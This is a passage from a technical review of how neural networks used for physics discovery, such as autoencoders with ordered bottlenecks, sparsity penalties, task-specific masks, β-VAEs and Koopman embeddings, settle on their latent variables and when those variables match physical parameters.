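| Principal components | 33 | 37 | 39 | 38 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates are close to twice the true values, probably because the disks have hard edges. Moving a disk twice as far changes about twice as many pixels, which doubles the squared distance between the images, so the distance grows only with the square root of the shift. For one disk, the number of neighbours within a distance r then grows like r⁶ instead of r³. The ordered bottleneck avoids this problem, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates depend on the network's architecture and on how well it trains.

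Ho and colleagues found an ordering of disks. Smooth changes in the latent variables moved the disks or changed their sizes, which they cautiously take as a sign that the variables may encode position and size. This doesn't show that any single variable represents a radius. The order of the disks isn't a property of the scene, because exchanging two disks gives the same image. A large disk covers more pixels than a small one, so encoding it first reduces the loss more.

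### The instrument decides the order

A simple example shows how this can mislead. Let a and b be two independent physical quantities with variances 4 and 1, and suppose an instrument records

x₁ = a, x₂ = a + b.

The measurements have variances 4 and 5 and covariance 4. The direction of largest variance is about (0.66, 0.75), so a linear autoencoder with nested dropout learns, up to scale,

z₁ = 0.66x₁ + 0.75x₂ ≈ 1.41a + 0.75b.

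The first latent variable, z₁, mixes the two quantities, although they are independent and the instrument records one of them directly. The mixture is easy to miss because about 93% of the variance of z₁ comes from a. The correlation between z₁ and a is 0.97, so a plot of one against the other would look as if the network had recovered a.

Now suppose that another instrument records the same system as

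x₁ = a + b, x₂ = a − b.

Both measurements have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The direction of largest variance is (1, 1)/√2, so z₁ is 1.41a and z₂ is 1.41b. Each latent variable contains only one of the two quantities, although each measurement mixes them. The system, the network and the training procedure are the same in both cases.

Changing only the units can change z₁. If the first instrument reports x₁ in centimetres and x₂ in millimetres, the values of x₂ become ten times larger and z₁ becomes about 10.05a + 9.97b, which is almost proportional to a + b. Rescaling each measurement to variance 1, a common precaution, still gives a mixture for the first instrument, about 0.67a + 0.32b.

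Nonlinear networks order their variables by the same criterion, the error in reproducing the recorded data. In a film of a pendulum beside a window, changes in daylight affect every pixel while the rod covers only a few, so an ordered bottleneck would probably store the room's brightness before the pendulum's angle.

### How an encoder evades a penalty

A *sparsity penalty* lets training decide which variables to switch off. The most common one, called L1, adds the absolute values of the latent variables to the loss:

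L = error + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|).

An L1 penalty adds λ|z| to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Reducing z from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.02 to 1.01, so a variable that contributes too little to the output shrinks all the way to zero. With a penalty on z², the same reduction has less effect when z is small, so small values usually remain.

A *learned gate* is a mask whose values training adjusts. It multiplies each latent variable by a number gᵢ between 0 and 1, and the penalty applies to the gates:

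z̃ᵢ = gᵢzᵢ, L = error + λ(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K).

The network can bring both penalties arbitrarily close to zero without removing any latent variables, by rescaling them. If the encoder divides every latent variable by 100 and the decoder multiplies by 100, the output is the same but the L1 penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. With gates, the encoder can multiply zᵢ by 100 while gᵢ falls from 1 to 0.01. The product gᵢzᵢ doesn't change, so the decoder receives the same information through a gate that appears almost closed.

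Several measures close the loophole. Fixing the scale of the latent variables, for instance by giving each one variance 1, prevents them from shrinking. Penalising large decoder weights also limits the shrinking, which stops when it would add more to the decoder penalty than it removes from the latent penalty. Noise of a fixed size added after the encoder obscures variables that have become too small. For gates, the surest check is to set the small ones to exactly zero and measure the error again.

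Once the scale is fixed, an L1 penalty distinguishes between rotations, but it doesn't always favour the physical variables. Compare two quantities a and b with their 45-degree mixtures, (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If only one quantity is non-zero at a time and its size is 1, the penalty is 1 for the pair (a, b) and 1.41 for the mixtures, so minimising it selects the original quantities. If a and b are instead independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the pair and 0.94 for the mixtures, so minimising it selects the mixtures.

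For a pendulum making small swings of a fixed size, in units where θ = cos t and ω = −sin t, the L1 penalty averages 4/π however the θ and ω axes are rotated, so it doesn't favor θ and ω over the mixtures u and v from the first section. L1 recovers physical variables only when they are inactive much of the time, which is an assumption about the system.

### Gates for heat transport

Gates that depend on scale would suit a problem in which the number of relevant variables changes with the scale of observation, such as heat flow in a solid. Over long distances and times, heat spreads by diffusion, and the temperature at each point is enough to predict what happens next. Over very short distances and times, the particles that carry the heat barely collide, so predicting the heat flow requires more information about how they are moving.

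Zhu (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport*, proposes a network whose gates depend on this scale. Each gate gᵢ is a function of four quantities: the distance particles travel between collisions relative to the size of the system, the time between collisions relative to the observation time, the spatial resolution, and the length of the forecast. The penalty is the expected number of open gates. Ideally, gates would close as the scale grows, leaving the latent variables that matter for large-scale heat flow.

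Zhu describes this network in an appendix as a future extension and did not run it. All the paper's numerical results come from linear models with a fixed number of variables, and most of these had to be trained separately for each number. Zhu also says soft gates are not sufficient evidence by themselves, because an encoder can rescale a variable behind a weak gate. He proposes fixing the normalisation of the latent variables, limiting how much the network can amplify them, and evaluating the model after removing the weak ones completely. Even then, he warns against reading individual gates as distinct physical modes, since a reparametrisation would redistribute the same information among them. He recommends comparing the whole space that the retained variables span, and choosing their number by the error on new data instead of by the penalty.

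In the simplest system from the linear experiments, energy moves left, moves right or stands still. Zhu prepared two states with the same total energy and the same heat flow at every point. One state had more moving energy, split equally between left and right, and less standing still. The moving energy soon leaves its starting point, so the two energy profiles separate, and any model that stores only energy and heat flow must get at least one of the two futures wrong. The linear model with three variables recovered the missing quantity. When Zhu removed that quantity and retrained the rest, the model did not regain its original accuracy.

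He then simulated a system with 32 energy channels. Deleting one direction from a model with 24 variables raised the relative prediction error from 0.0005 to 0.082. Retraining the model's dynamics with the other 23 variables held fixed reduced it only to 0.054. The deleted direction combined channels with several collision rates, so it didn't correspond to any one of the system's natural modes. Changing the latent coordinates altered how closely each variable matched a physical quantity, but didn't change the direction itself or the predictions.

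The number of variables selected depended on the accuracy required. A 1% tolerance on the predicted energy and heat flow gave 16 variables, and a 0.1% tolerance gave 24. When Zhu also required the model's internal state to stay close to the encoded true state, the numbers rose to 24 and 32, and 32 is no reduction.

### Masks that depend on the task

The penalties so far apply to a latent variable's existence or size, regardless of what the variable is for. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020) penalizes its use instead. The network extends SciNet, which several of the same researchers had helped to develop, from one decoder to several. Each decoder, called an agent, answers a different type of question and receives the latent variables through its own filter. A filter can add enough noise to a variable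 to effectively switch it off for that agent. The loss combines the errors in the answers with the amount of information that passes through all the filters.

They explain the idea with the mass m and charge q of a particle. In fixed units, the pair m + q and m − q holds the same information as m and q. In their example, one agent needs only the mass, another only the charge, and a third both. If the latent variables are m and q, the filters pass one, one and two variables, four in total. If they are m + q and m − q, every agent needs both variables and the total is six. Minimising communication therefore selects m and q.

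In the first demonstration, agents have to predict the motion of their own charged particle, with or without other charged particles present. The network separated the parameters that matter only for one particle's own motion from those that affect the interaction. The second demonstration uses a pair of qubits. The network separated the parameters of each qubit from those that describe the quantum correlations between the two, and the result resembled a standard description from quantum theory. For cases where the correct answer can't be read directly from the data, the researchers combined the method with reinforcement learning, in which agents first learn by trial and error which actions work.

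This criterion doesn't depend on variance, so it would handle both instruments in the earlier example equally well, as long as some agent needs only a and another needs only b. Like other masks, it is vulnerable to rescaling, but in the opposite direction, because an encoder can enlarge a variable until noise of a fixed size no longer obscures it. The noise therefore has to be set relative to the variable's spread.

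How finely the latent variables are separated depends on the set of tasks. If every agent that needs one of a qubit's two parameters also needs the other, mixing them incurs no penalty. If every agent predicts how a particle accelerates in an electric field, the answers depend only on the ratio q/m, and a single latent variable for that ratio is enough. Separating mass from charge requires an experiment in which only one of them matters, which is also how physicists distinguish the two. The choice of experiments therefore partly determines which variables the network recovers. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the assumption is explicit, whereas a method based on the statistics of the data may reflect unnoticed biases in how people collected them.

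### Messages that turn into forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, combined a sparsity penalty with an architecture modelled on Newtonian mechanics. They simulated groups of 4 or 8 particles in two or three dimensions, interacting through springs, gravity-like forces, electric charges and other laws, and trained a *graph network* to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, from a pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part computes the acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties.

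Adding the messages together rules out most reparametrisations. Suppose two forces act on a particle along a line and each message is the cube of a force. Forces of 1 and 1 give messages that add up to 2, and so do forces of about 1.26 and 0. The total force is 2 in the first case and about 1.26 in the second, so the network can't recover the acceleration from the sum of the messages. If each message is instead a fixed invertible matrix times the force, the messages add up to the same matrix times the total force, and the second part of the network can invert the matrix to recover that total. Cranmer and colleagues therefore expect that if the messages have only as many components as the force, they will match the true forces up to a linear map, such as a rotation.

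Messages with more components than there are spatial dimensions have room for other content. The researchers compared four networks. The standard network used messages with 100 components, and the bottleneck network used exactly as many components as there were spatial dimensions, 2 or 3. The other two also used 100 components, one with an L1 penalty on the messages and the other with a penalty for departing from a fixed Gaussian distribution, called KL below. The researchers took the 2 or 3 message components that varied most in each network and fitted each with a linear combination of the true force components. In the table, 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relation.

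| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| 1/r attraction, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r attraction, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² attraction, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² attraction, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
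| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |

For springs and attraction, the L1 penalty turned messages with no visible relation to the forces into almost perfect linear copies of them, although the network was not given the number of spatial dimensions. The researchers then ran *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on the most important message component and recovered known force laws. The fit ignores scale, so the result would hold even if the network had reduced the penalty by shrinking its messages and then amplifying their sum. It also means that the strength of the forces can't be determined from the messages.

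In the simulations with charges, the L1 messages had essentially no linear relation to the forces, even though the penalty had the same form and strength as in the simulations where it succeeded. The bottleneck messages still reached 0.947 and 0.980. Prediction error doesn't show which constraint to trust, because the L1 network predicted accelerations best in most of the simulations, ahead of the bottleneck network with the correct number of components.

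## When does pressing latent variables to be independent separate physical parameters?

The KL penalty in Cranmer and colleagues' comparison comes from the *variational autoencoder*. This type of autoencoder adds noise to its latent variables and penalises each one that carries information despite the noise. The penalty also discourages the latent variables from depending on one another, which appeals to physicists because experimenters can often set a system's parameters independently. In several simulations the method recovered such parameters almost perfectly, but the result depends on how the experimenter varied them and how each one affects the data.

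### Noise and a penalty

An ordinary encoder computes one value for each latent variable. The encoder of a variational autoencoder computes two, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σε,

where ε is a new random number each time, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is

L = error + β · (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_K).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of z for a given input with the *prior*, a distribution fixed in advance, which is normally the same as that of ε. For one latent variable,

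KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The standard variational autoencoder has β = 1, and a *β-VAE* uses some other weight.

An unused latent variable has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, so its penalty is ½(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0 and the decoder receives only noise from it. An informative variable might have σ = 0.1 and a mean that varies from input to input. An input with μ = 1 then has a penalty of ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 2.31. If the means have variance 0.99 across the data, so that z has a total variance of 1, the average penalty is 2.30. With the total variance at 1, the average penalty equals −ln σ, so halving σ adds 0.69.

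Together, the noise and the μ² term close the rescaling loophole in both directions.

A simple linear case shows why surplus variables switch off. Suppose a physical quantity accounts for a variance V in the decoder's output, and one latent variable encodes it with noise σ. The best decoder then has an average error of Vσ², and the two parts of the loss add up to

Vσ² − β ln σ.

This is smallest at σ² = β/(2V) if V is larger than β/2. If V is smaller, the best choice is σ = 1, and the variable *collapses* to the prior and carries no information. A surplus variable has V = 0, so it collapses for any positive β. Storing the same quantity twice increases the penalty. Two noisy copies that together are as accurate as one variable with σ = 0.1 have a total penalty of 3.92, compared with 2.30 for the single variable.

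In this setting, β sets how much a quantity must affect the output before the network encodes it, so the number of active latent variables depends on β as well as on the system.

Lu, Kim and Soljačić (2020), in *Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning*, connect the penalty to independence by splitting its average into three parts: the information the latent variables hold about the input, the dependence among the latent variables, and the mismatch between each variable's overall distribution and the prior. For two normally distributed latent variables, the dependence part is 0.51 if their correlation is 0.8 and zero if they are independent. But two independent normal variables of equal variance remain independent under any rotation, so the dependence part cannot distinguish them from rotated mixtures of them. A general theorem extends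 the problem to other distributions.

### The damped pendulum

Iten and colleagues used this penalty in their SciNet experiment with damped pendulums. The position x of each pendulum obeys

m d²x/dt² = −κx − b dx/dt,

where m is the mass, κ the stiffness and b the damping. Every simulated pendulum had a mass of 1 kilogram and started in the same way. The researchers varied κ between 5 and 10 kg/s² and b between 0.5 and 1 kg/s. The 50 observed positions covered the first five seconds, and the questions reached up to ten seconds.

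With three latent variables and β = 0.001, the typical error was below 2% of the initial amplitude. One latent variable changed almost linearly with the damping and hardly responded to the stiffness. Another changed almost linearly with the stiffness and did not respond to the damping. The third stayed nearly constant, although the network was not given the number of physical parameters.

Iten and colleagues describe the stiffness variable as the frequency, since the stiffness κ largely sets how fast the pendulum swings. Damping also affects the frequency, but lowers it by at most 2.5% in these simulations, so a variable for frequency would look much like one for stiffness.

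The researchers varied stiffness and damping independently, and they state that their results hold "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling". The simulation therefore suited the penalty, which favours independent latent variables. If stiffer pendulums had also been more heavily damped, two latent variables that matched stiffness and damping would have depended on each other and increased the penalty.

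### Waves, flames and drifting dye

Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to systems that vary in space as well as time. Their encoder computes up to five latent variables from a recording of the system. The decoder receives the starting state of another recording with the same parameters and predicts what follows, step by step. Because the decoder already has the starting state, the latent variables only need to describe the law of motion.

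Unusually, the latent variables set the weights of the decoder's filters, which compute each point's next value from the values around it. Changing a latent variable therefore changes the local rule by which the system evolves. Coefficients play a similar role in partial differential equations, which relate changes in time to differences in space.

The researchers simulated three such equations and compared the active latent variables with the true parameters. In the table, R² is the share of a parameter's variance that a linear fit explains.

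| Equation | Example of what it describes | Varied parameters | Active latent variables (of 5) | R², clean data | R², 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Flame fronts | Viscous damping | 1 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | Light pulses | Strength of the nonlinearity | 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Convection–diffusion | Dye in a moving fluid | Diffusion constant, two velocity components | 3 | 0.963 (diffusion), 0.997 and 0.998 (velocity) | 0.959 (diffusion), 0.994 and 0.996 (velocity) |

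The method found the correct number of active variables each time. For the flame-front equation, which is chaotic, it still found the single relevant variable from only ten training recordings, though less accurately.

The velocity scores need careful interpretation because they come from fitting each velocity component with two latent variables together. The two variables encoded a rotated version of the velocity vector, so neither one was the horizontal or vertical velocity. This is expected if no direction in the fluid is special.

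Lu and colleagues also drew the true parameters from normal or nearly normal distributions, the same shape as the prior, which makes a linear relation between the latent variables and the parameters likely. For a parameter with another distribution, they expect the latent variable to match the parameter after a nonlinear rescaling that makes its distribution normal. A linear fit isn't a sensitive test for this rescaling, since it would still give an R² of about 0.95 for a uniformly distributed parameter.

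Lu and colleagues note an exception for periodic parameters, such as an angle that can take every direction. A circle cannot be mapped onto a line without cutting it, so a single latent variable may not rise or fall steadily with the angle. The network may instead represent the angle as a ring in two latent variables.

### What the data reveal

In these simulations, each parameter had its own effect on the recordings. The match between latent variables and parameters was less direct in a further experiment by Lu and colleagues. They simulated light pulses in 200 optical fibres and varied four parameters, the radii and permittivities of the core's two layers. The network used three latent variables, none of which was meant to match a radius or a permittivity. Two directions in the latent space matched quantities that govern how a pulse travels, its group velocity (R² = 0.966) and the leading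 term in how it spreads (R² = 0.863). Finer corrections to the spreading also affect the pulse, but they varied together with these two quantities, so they had no latent variables of their own.

The other active direction matched no term in the standard approximate equation for the pulse. When the researchers varied it and kept the rest fixed, the phase of the light shifted. They traced this direction to imperfect preparation of the data, so it reflected a real regularity in the recordings but not a fibre property they had set out to measure.

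In a study of heat flow, three independent parameters had only a single combined effect on the measured temperatures. Luo, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Data-driven discovery of thermal illusions through latent-space geometry*, simulated heat flowing from left to right past a round core inside a shell. They drew three conductivities independently from the range 0.1 to 10: one for the core, one for radial heat flow in the shell and one for flow around it. For each of 9,000 combinations, they recorded the temperature at 620 points outside the shell.

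One study gave a β-VAE five latent variables and gradually raised β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴. As β rose, the surplus variables collapsed and one remained active. A much larger β made the reconstruction error rise sharply, a sign that the penalty had begun to remove information the decoder needed. Raising β until the error rises sharply is a way to search for the number of variables without training a separate network for each possible number.

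Finding one variable makes physical sense. In a large, uniform medium, a round object disturbs a steady heat flow in a pattern of fixed shape, and only the pattern's strength depends on the object's material. Many combinations of conductivities produce the same strength, so they can't be distinguished from outside the object.

Luo and colleagues used this to hide a core almost completely inside a shell with a radial conductivity of 0.2 and a circular conductivity of 4.8. The effective temperature gradient at the shell's outer edge was −135.0, −134.7 and −134.7 kelvin per unit of length for core conductivities of 0.1, 5 and 10, compared with −133.3 with no object. The one active variable is therefore a useful physical quantity, but it is not one of the three parameters the researchers varied. Varying parameters independently does not help separate them if the instrument records only their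 combined effect.

### Deciding which variables are active

In both studies, a latent variable counted as active if its mean μ varied a lot across the data while its noise σ stayed small. Other criteria can mislead. In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, a paper on models that replace a computationally intensive simulation with a few variables, Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged the latent variables of a β-VAE by standard deviation and by KL penalty, and the two measures gave conflicting results.

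For a periodic flow behind two flat plates, they trained a network with ten latent variables, although two are enough. With β = 10⁻⁴, the variable with the second-highest KL penalty had the lowest standard deviation, and changing it hardly altered the flow. In a model of the water pressure on an aircraft's fuselage during an emergency landing at sea, the variable with the highest penalty also had almost no effect. Standard deviation was an unreliable guide to a variable's influence in that model too. Two variables had nearly the same standard deviation, but only the one with a high penalty changed the output meaningfully.

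The formula shows how this can happen. A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 for every input has a penalty of 1.81 but carries no information about the input, because its mean never changes. When β is very small, training does little to remove it. Conversely, a collapsed variable still fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 if the noise is included, as Schwarz and colleagues appear to have done. They then made a more direct check by varying each latent variable to see whether the output changed.

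They also compared the β-VAE with two noise-free autoencoders. One penalises latent variables that are not *orthogonal*, which is nearly the same as being uncorrelated if their averages are zero. The other penalises correlations directly. For the periodic flow, the β-VAE did not learn to reconstruct the data when β was 0.01 or more, while both noise-free networks trained at every penalty weight from 10⁻⁵ to 1. With ten latent variables, the network that penalised correlations used two of them when the weight was 0.1 or 1 and four when it was 0.01, but the network that penalised non-orthogonality did not single out two.

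However, low correlation is a weaker condition than independence. The periodic flow repeats exactly, so it has one state variable, its phase φ, which runs around a circle. Over a full cycle, cos φ and sin φ have zero correlation, but each determines the other up to its sign. Two uncorrelated latent variables can therefore be two coordinates of a single physical variable.

### Correlated factors stay mixed

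In observational data, physical parameters often vary together. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of people's height and foot length. Each could vary without the other, but a network trained only on real people may encode a general "size" instead of encoding height and foot length separately.

Suppose two normally distributed parameters a and b each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Latent variables equal to a and b would incur a dependence penalty of 0.51. The mixtures a + b and b − a, rescaled to variance 1, are independent and incur no penalty. The same is true of a and b − 0.8a. Every pair that avoids the penalty contains at least one mixture, so the penalty discourages the separation it is supposed to produce.

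Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are correlated, a model whose prior treats the latent variables as independent can match the distribution of the data perfectly only if its latent variables mix those factors.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 4,260 models, most of them without labels, on images whose true factors they knew. In one data set, they correlated object size with viewing angle. Their score for how hard it was to separate these two factors rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The median for the other pairs of factors stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The increase was much smaller in two other data sets, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20, so the strength of the effect also depends on the images.

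When size and angle were strongly correlated, one latent variable often changed them together along the trend in the data, and the other moved them away from it. The best of these models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. Its latent variables held the same information as the two factors but mixed them, and even testing on new combinations did not reveal the mixing.

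A little extra information fixes much of the problem. A linear correction that used the true size and angle of 100 images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 in the most correlated case and from 0.26 to 0.10 in the next. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without telling the network which one, often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the correlation. Experimenters can produce such pairs in a laboratory by changing one setting at a time, but astronomers usually can't.

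*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can place correlated factors in separate, independent groups of latent variables, even when every example is labelled. It proposes training for *conditional* independence instead, which lets the groups be correlated as the factors are and penalises only the dependence that remains after accounting for the known factors.

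### How the noise chooses the axes

When the physical parameters are independent, pressing the latent variables to be independent can't by itself explain why SciNet found stiffness and damping rather than two mixtures of them, because rotating two independent normal latent variables doesn't change their dependence. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace the choice to a restriction that people adopt for convenience when building these networks. The encoder adds noise to each latent variable that is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. Without that restriction, a rotation would leave the loss unchanged.

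Their example is a decoder that turns two latent variables x and y into three outputs:

4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y.

Noise in x adds (16 + 9 + 25)σₓ² = 50σₓ² to the squared error, and noise in y adds 3σᵧ². For fixed means and small noise, the KL penalty depends only on the product p = σₓσᵧ. The network can therefore put less noise on x and more on y without raising the penalty, which lowers the error to a minimum of 2√(50 · 3) · p, or about 24.5p.

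If the latent variables are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, both latent variables strongly affect the output. The factors 50 and 3 therefore become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error rises to 52.4p. The penalty is unchanged but the error more than doubles, so training favours the original axes over this rotation.

Turning the original axes by about 5 degrees, however, lowers the error to 23.2p. At that angle, the two latent variables change the output in exactly perpendicular directions, which x and y do not. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, for a simplified form of the loss, perpendicular effects are optimal around every data point, even when the decoder is nonlinear. The network thus performs a local version of principal component analysis, and it recovers x and y here only to the extent that their effects are nearly perpendicular.

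One test of this explanation let the encoder add correlated noise, which removes the preference for particular axes. On images of simple shapes, a separation score (1 is best) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. On points from a square mapped linearly into three dimensions, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same as for an ordinary autoencoder. The scores varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that much of the separation came from the form of the noise and not from the penalty on dependence.

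This explains several of the earlier results. When size and viewing angle were correlated, many pairs of mixtures would have been independent, and the networks tended to learn the ones along and across the trend. In the fluid, the two velocity components affect the data equally, so training does not favor horizontal and vertical over any other rotation of them. For the same reason, the instrument and its units can change which variables the network learns, as they can with nested dropout.

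This bias can still be useful. Rolínek and colleagues argue that it favours separation when the factors differ in how strongly they affect the data, as x and y do in their example, and physicists tend to name parameters that have distinguishable effects.

The damped pendulum fits this description well. A small increase in damping changes the position at time t roughly in proportion to t cos ωt, where ω is the angular frequency, and a small increase in stiffness changes it roughly in proportion to t sin ωt. Both effects fade at the same rate. For a pendulum in the middle of the simulated range, the two patterns are within about 8 degrees of perpendicular over the ten seconds. If both parameters vary evenly over their ranges, stiffness also has three to four times as much effect as damping. The noise would therefore favour latent variables close to stiffness and damping even if the penalty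 did nothing else to separate them. Retraining SciNet with correlated noise, as Rolínek and colleagues did with their image networks, would show how much of its success depends on this.

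## How does asking for simple dynamics shape the coordinates?

Masks and noise limit what each latent variable holds, but not how it changes from one moment to the next. For state variables, constraining that change can help select the coordinates. Reparametrisations usually make the change more complicated, so training that permits only simple changes rules out many of them. How many remain depends on which changes count as simple.

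### Adding a constant every week

Iten and colleagues applied a very strict rule of this kind to a simulated night sky. The input was a pair of angles, θ_S and θ_M, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. The researchers simulated 3,665 weekly observations within Copernicus' lifetime, with both planets moving around the Sun on circles at constant speed. SciNet received the angles for one week and had to predict them for the next 20 weeks, and later in training for 50. It encoded the input into two latent variables, r = (r₁, r₂), and could move them forward only by adding the same learned pair of numbers b every week:

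r(t + 1) = r(t) + b.

One decoder, the same for every week, turned r into the predicted angles.

The angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, φ_E and φ_M, follow this rule. Earth's grows by about 6.90 degrees a week and Mars's by about 3.67. The Sun's direction as seen from Earth, θ_S, follows it too, because θ_S = φ_E + 180°. The input therefore already contained one of the two heliocentric angles, φ_E, shifted by half a turn.

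The apparent direction of Mars does not obey the rule, because it depends on where both planets are. With distances measured in units of Earth's orbit, Mars's orbit has a radius of about 1.52, and

tan θ_M = (1.52 sin φ_M − sin φ_E) / (1.52 cos φ_M − cos φ_E).

When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, θ_M grows by about 4.9 degrees a week. When Earth overtakes Mars, θ_M shrinks by about 2.5 degrees a week, which is the backward motion that puzzled ancient astronomers. No constant can produce both. To get a variable that moves evenly, the encoder has to compute something equivalent to

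φ_M = θ_M + arcsin(0.66 sin(θ_M − θ_S)).

SciNet predicted the angles with a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. Its two latent variables were linear combinations of φ_E and φ_M. (A summary box in the paper describes them as the angles themselves, but the main text and plots show combinations.) The rule can't separate the angles further, because such combinations also grow by a constant amount each week. If φ grows by a constant vector w each week, then r = Aφ + c, with A an invertible matrix and c a constant, grows by Aw. This is an affine match in the grades from the first section.

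The rule also permits some nonlinear mixtures. As long as the angles keep increasing past 360 degrees instead of resetting to zero, the combination 3.67φ_E − 6.90φ_M stays constant, because the contributions from Earth's and Mars's motion cancel. Any function of that combination could be added to a latent variable without changing its weekly step. Other parts of SciNet's training, such as the penalty on its noisy latent variables or the smoothness of the network, must therefore help explain why it learned linear combinations.

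SciNet's latent variables don't determine which body is at the centre, so they are weaker evidence than they seem for Iten and colleagues' conclusion that the network "switches to a heliocentric representation". The line from Earth to Mars is the sum of two rotating arrows, one with angle φ_M and length 1.52, the other with angle φ_E + 180° and length 1. A model with Earth at the centre can use the same two arrows, with Mars moving on a small circle whose centre travels around a large one. For circular orbits, this model and the heliocentric one need the same two angles, which grow at a constant rate, and predict the same positions in the sky.

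The simulation also made Mars's angle around the Sun grow at a constant rate. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and the angle grows about 45% faster at the nearest point to the Sun than at the farthest. With real positions, the quantity that grows at a constant rate would be the *mean anomaly*, the angle a planet would have if it moved at a constant rate with the same period. Astronomers use that quantity too, but it is not the planet's direction from the Sun. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that other systems may have no representation that follows such a simple rule, and suggest trying increasingly complex rules until the predictions are good enough.

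### Linear steps

A less restrictive rule multiplies the latent variables by a matrix at every step. This idea goes back to B. O. Koopman, who in 1931 described dynamics through functions of the state instead of the state itself. If F moves the state x forward by one step, a function g of the state changes from g(x) to g(F(x)). That operation is linear in g even when F is nonlinear, but it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. The useful functions, called *eigenfunctions*, are only multiplied by a number λ at each step, so g(F(x)) = λg(x). A few of them can serve as latent variables with linear dynamics.

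Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an autoencoder to find such functions. With encoder E, decoder D and step matrix K, three errors make up most of its loss:

- reconstruction: the difference between x₁ and D(E(x₁));
- prediction: the difference between the later state x_{m+1} and D(KᵐE(x₁));
- linearity: the difference between E(x_{m+1}) and KᵐE(x₁).

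The last two are averages over several values of m, the number of steps. The linearity error is the one that shapes the coordinates, because a network can predict well with any step function. *A Hybrid Framework for Efficient Koopman Operator Learning* (2025) describes this approach as a way to learn both the coordinates and the matrix.

The first test was a system that theory can solve:

dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁, dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²).

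The squared term makes the second equation nonlinear. In the coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ − 1.11x₁², the squared terms cancel, leaving dy₁/dt = −0.05y₁ and dy₂/dt = −y₂. The trained network produced one linear and one quadratic function of the inputs, as the theory requires, and rates close to −0.05 and −1.

Here the nonlinear part of the reparametrisation is meaningful, but linearity doesn't identify the variables completely. If y has linear dynamics with matrix K, then Ay has linear dynamics with matrix AKA⁻¹, for any invertible A. Requiring K to be diagonal removes most mixtures but leaves the scales free. Powers of a variable can also satisfy the requirement. x₁ and x₁³ are both eigenfunctions, with constant rates −0.05 and −0.15, and both rates correctly describe the same motion. The only obstacle to using x₁³ is that the decoder would have to compute a cube root, which has infinite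 slope at zero.

The pendulum is harder because larger swings take longer. Two latent variables and a fixed matrix can rotate every state through the same angle per step, but then every swing would take equally long. Lusch and colleagues therefore added a second network that sets the rotation frequency from the distance to the centre of the latent space. They trained the networks on 15,000 short simulated trajectories, and the input was the angle and angular velocity, not video. No swing had enough energy to carry the pendulum over the top.

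In the latent space, each swing became a nearly perfect circle whose radius followed the energy. The frequency fell from about 0.95 for the smallest swings to 0.4 for the largest, close to the exact theoretical values of 1 and, at the highest energy in the data, about 0.39.

The frequency is the most trustworthy thing this network learned, because relabelling a pendulum's states can't change how long a given swing takes to repeat. The latent variables can change without affecting that frequency. The distance from the centre can be any increasing function of the energy, and each circle can be turned by its own fixed angle, because in both cases every state still moves around its circle at the same rate. The learned coordinates are neither the angle nor the velocity that the network started with.

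Letting the frequency vary also makes the rule much easier to satisfy. Any family of closed, nested orbits can be drawn as circles with a suitable speed on each, whatever the force. Success therefore shows that the pendulum's motion is periodic and how its period depends on energy, but reveals little else about the law governing it.

### Short equations

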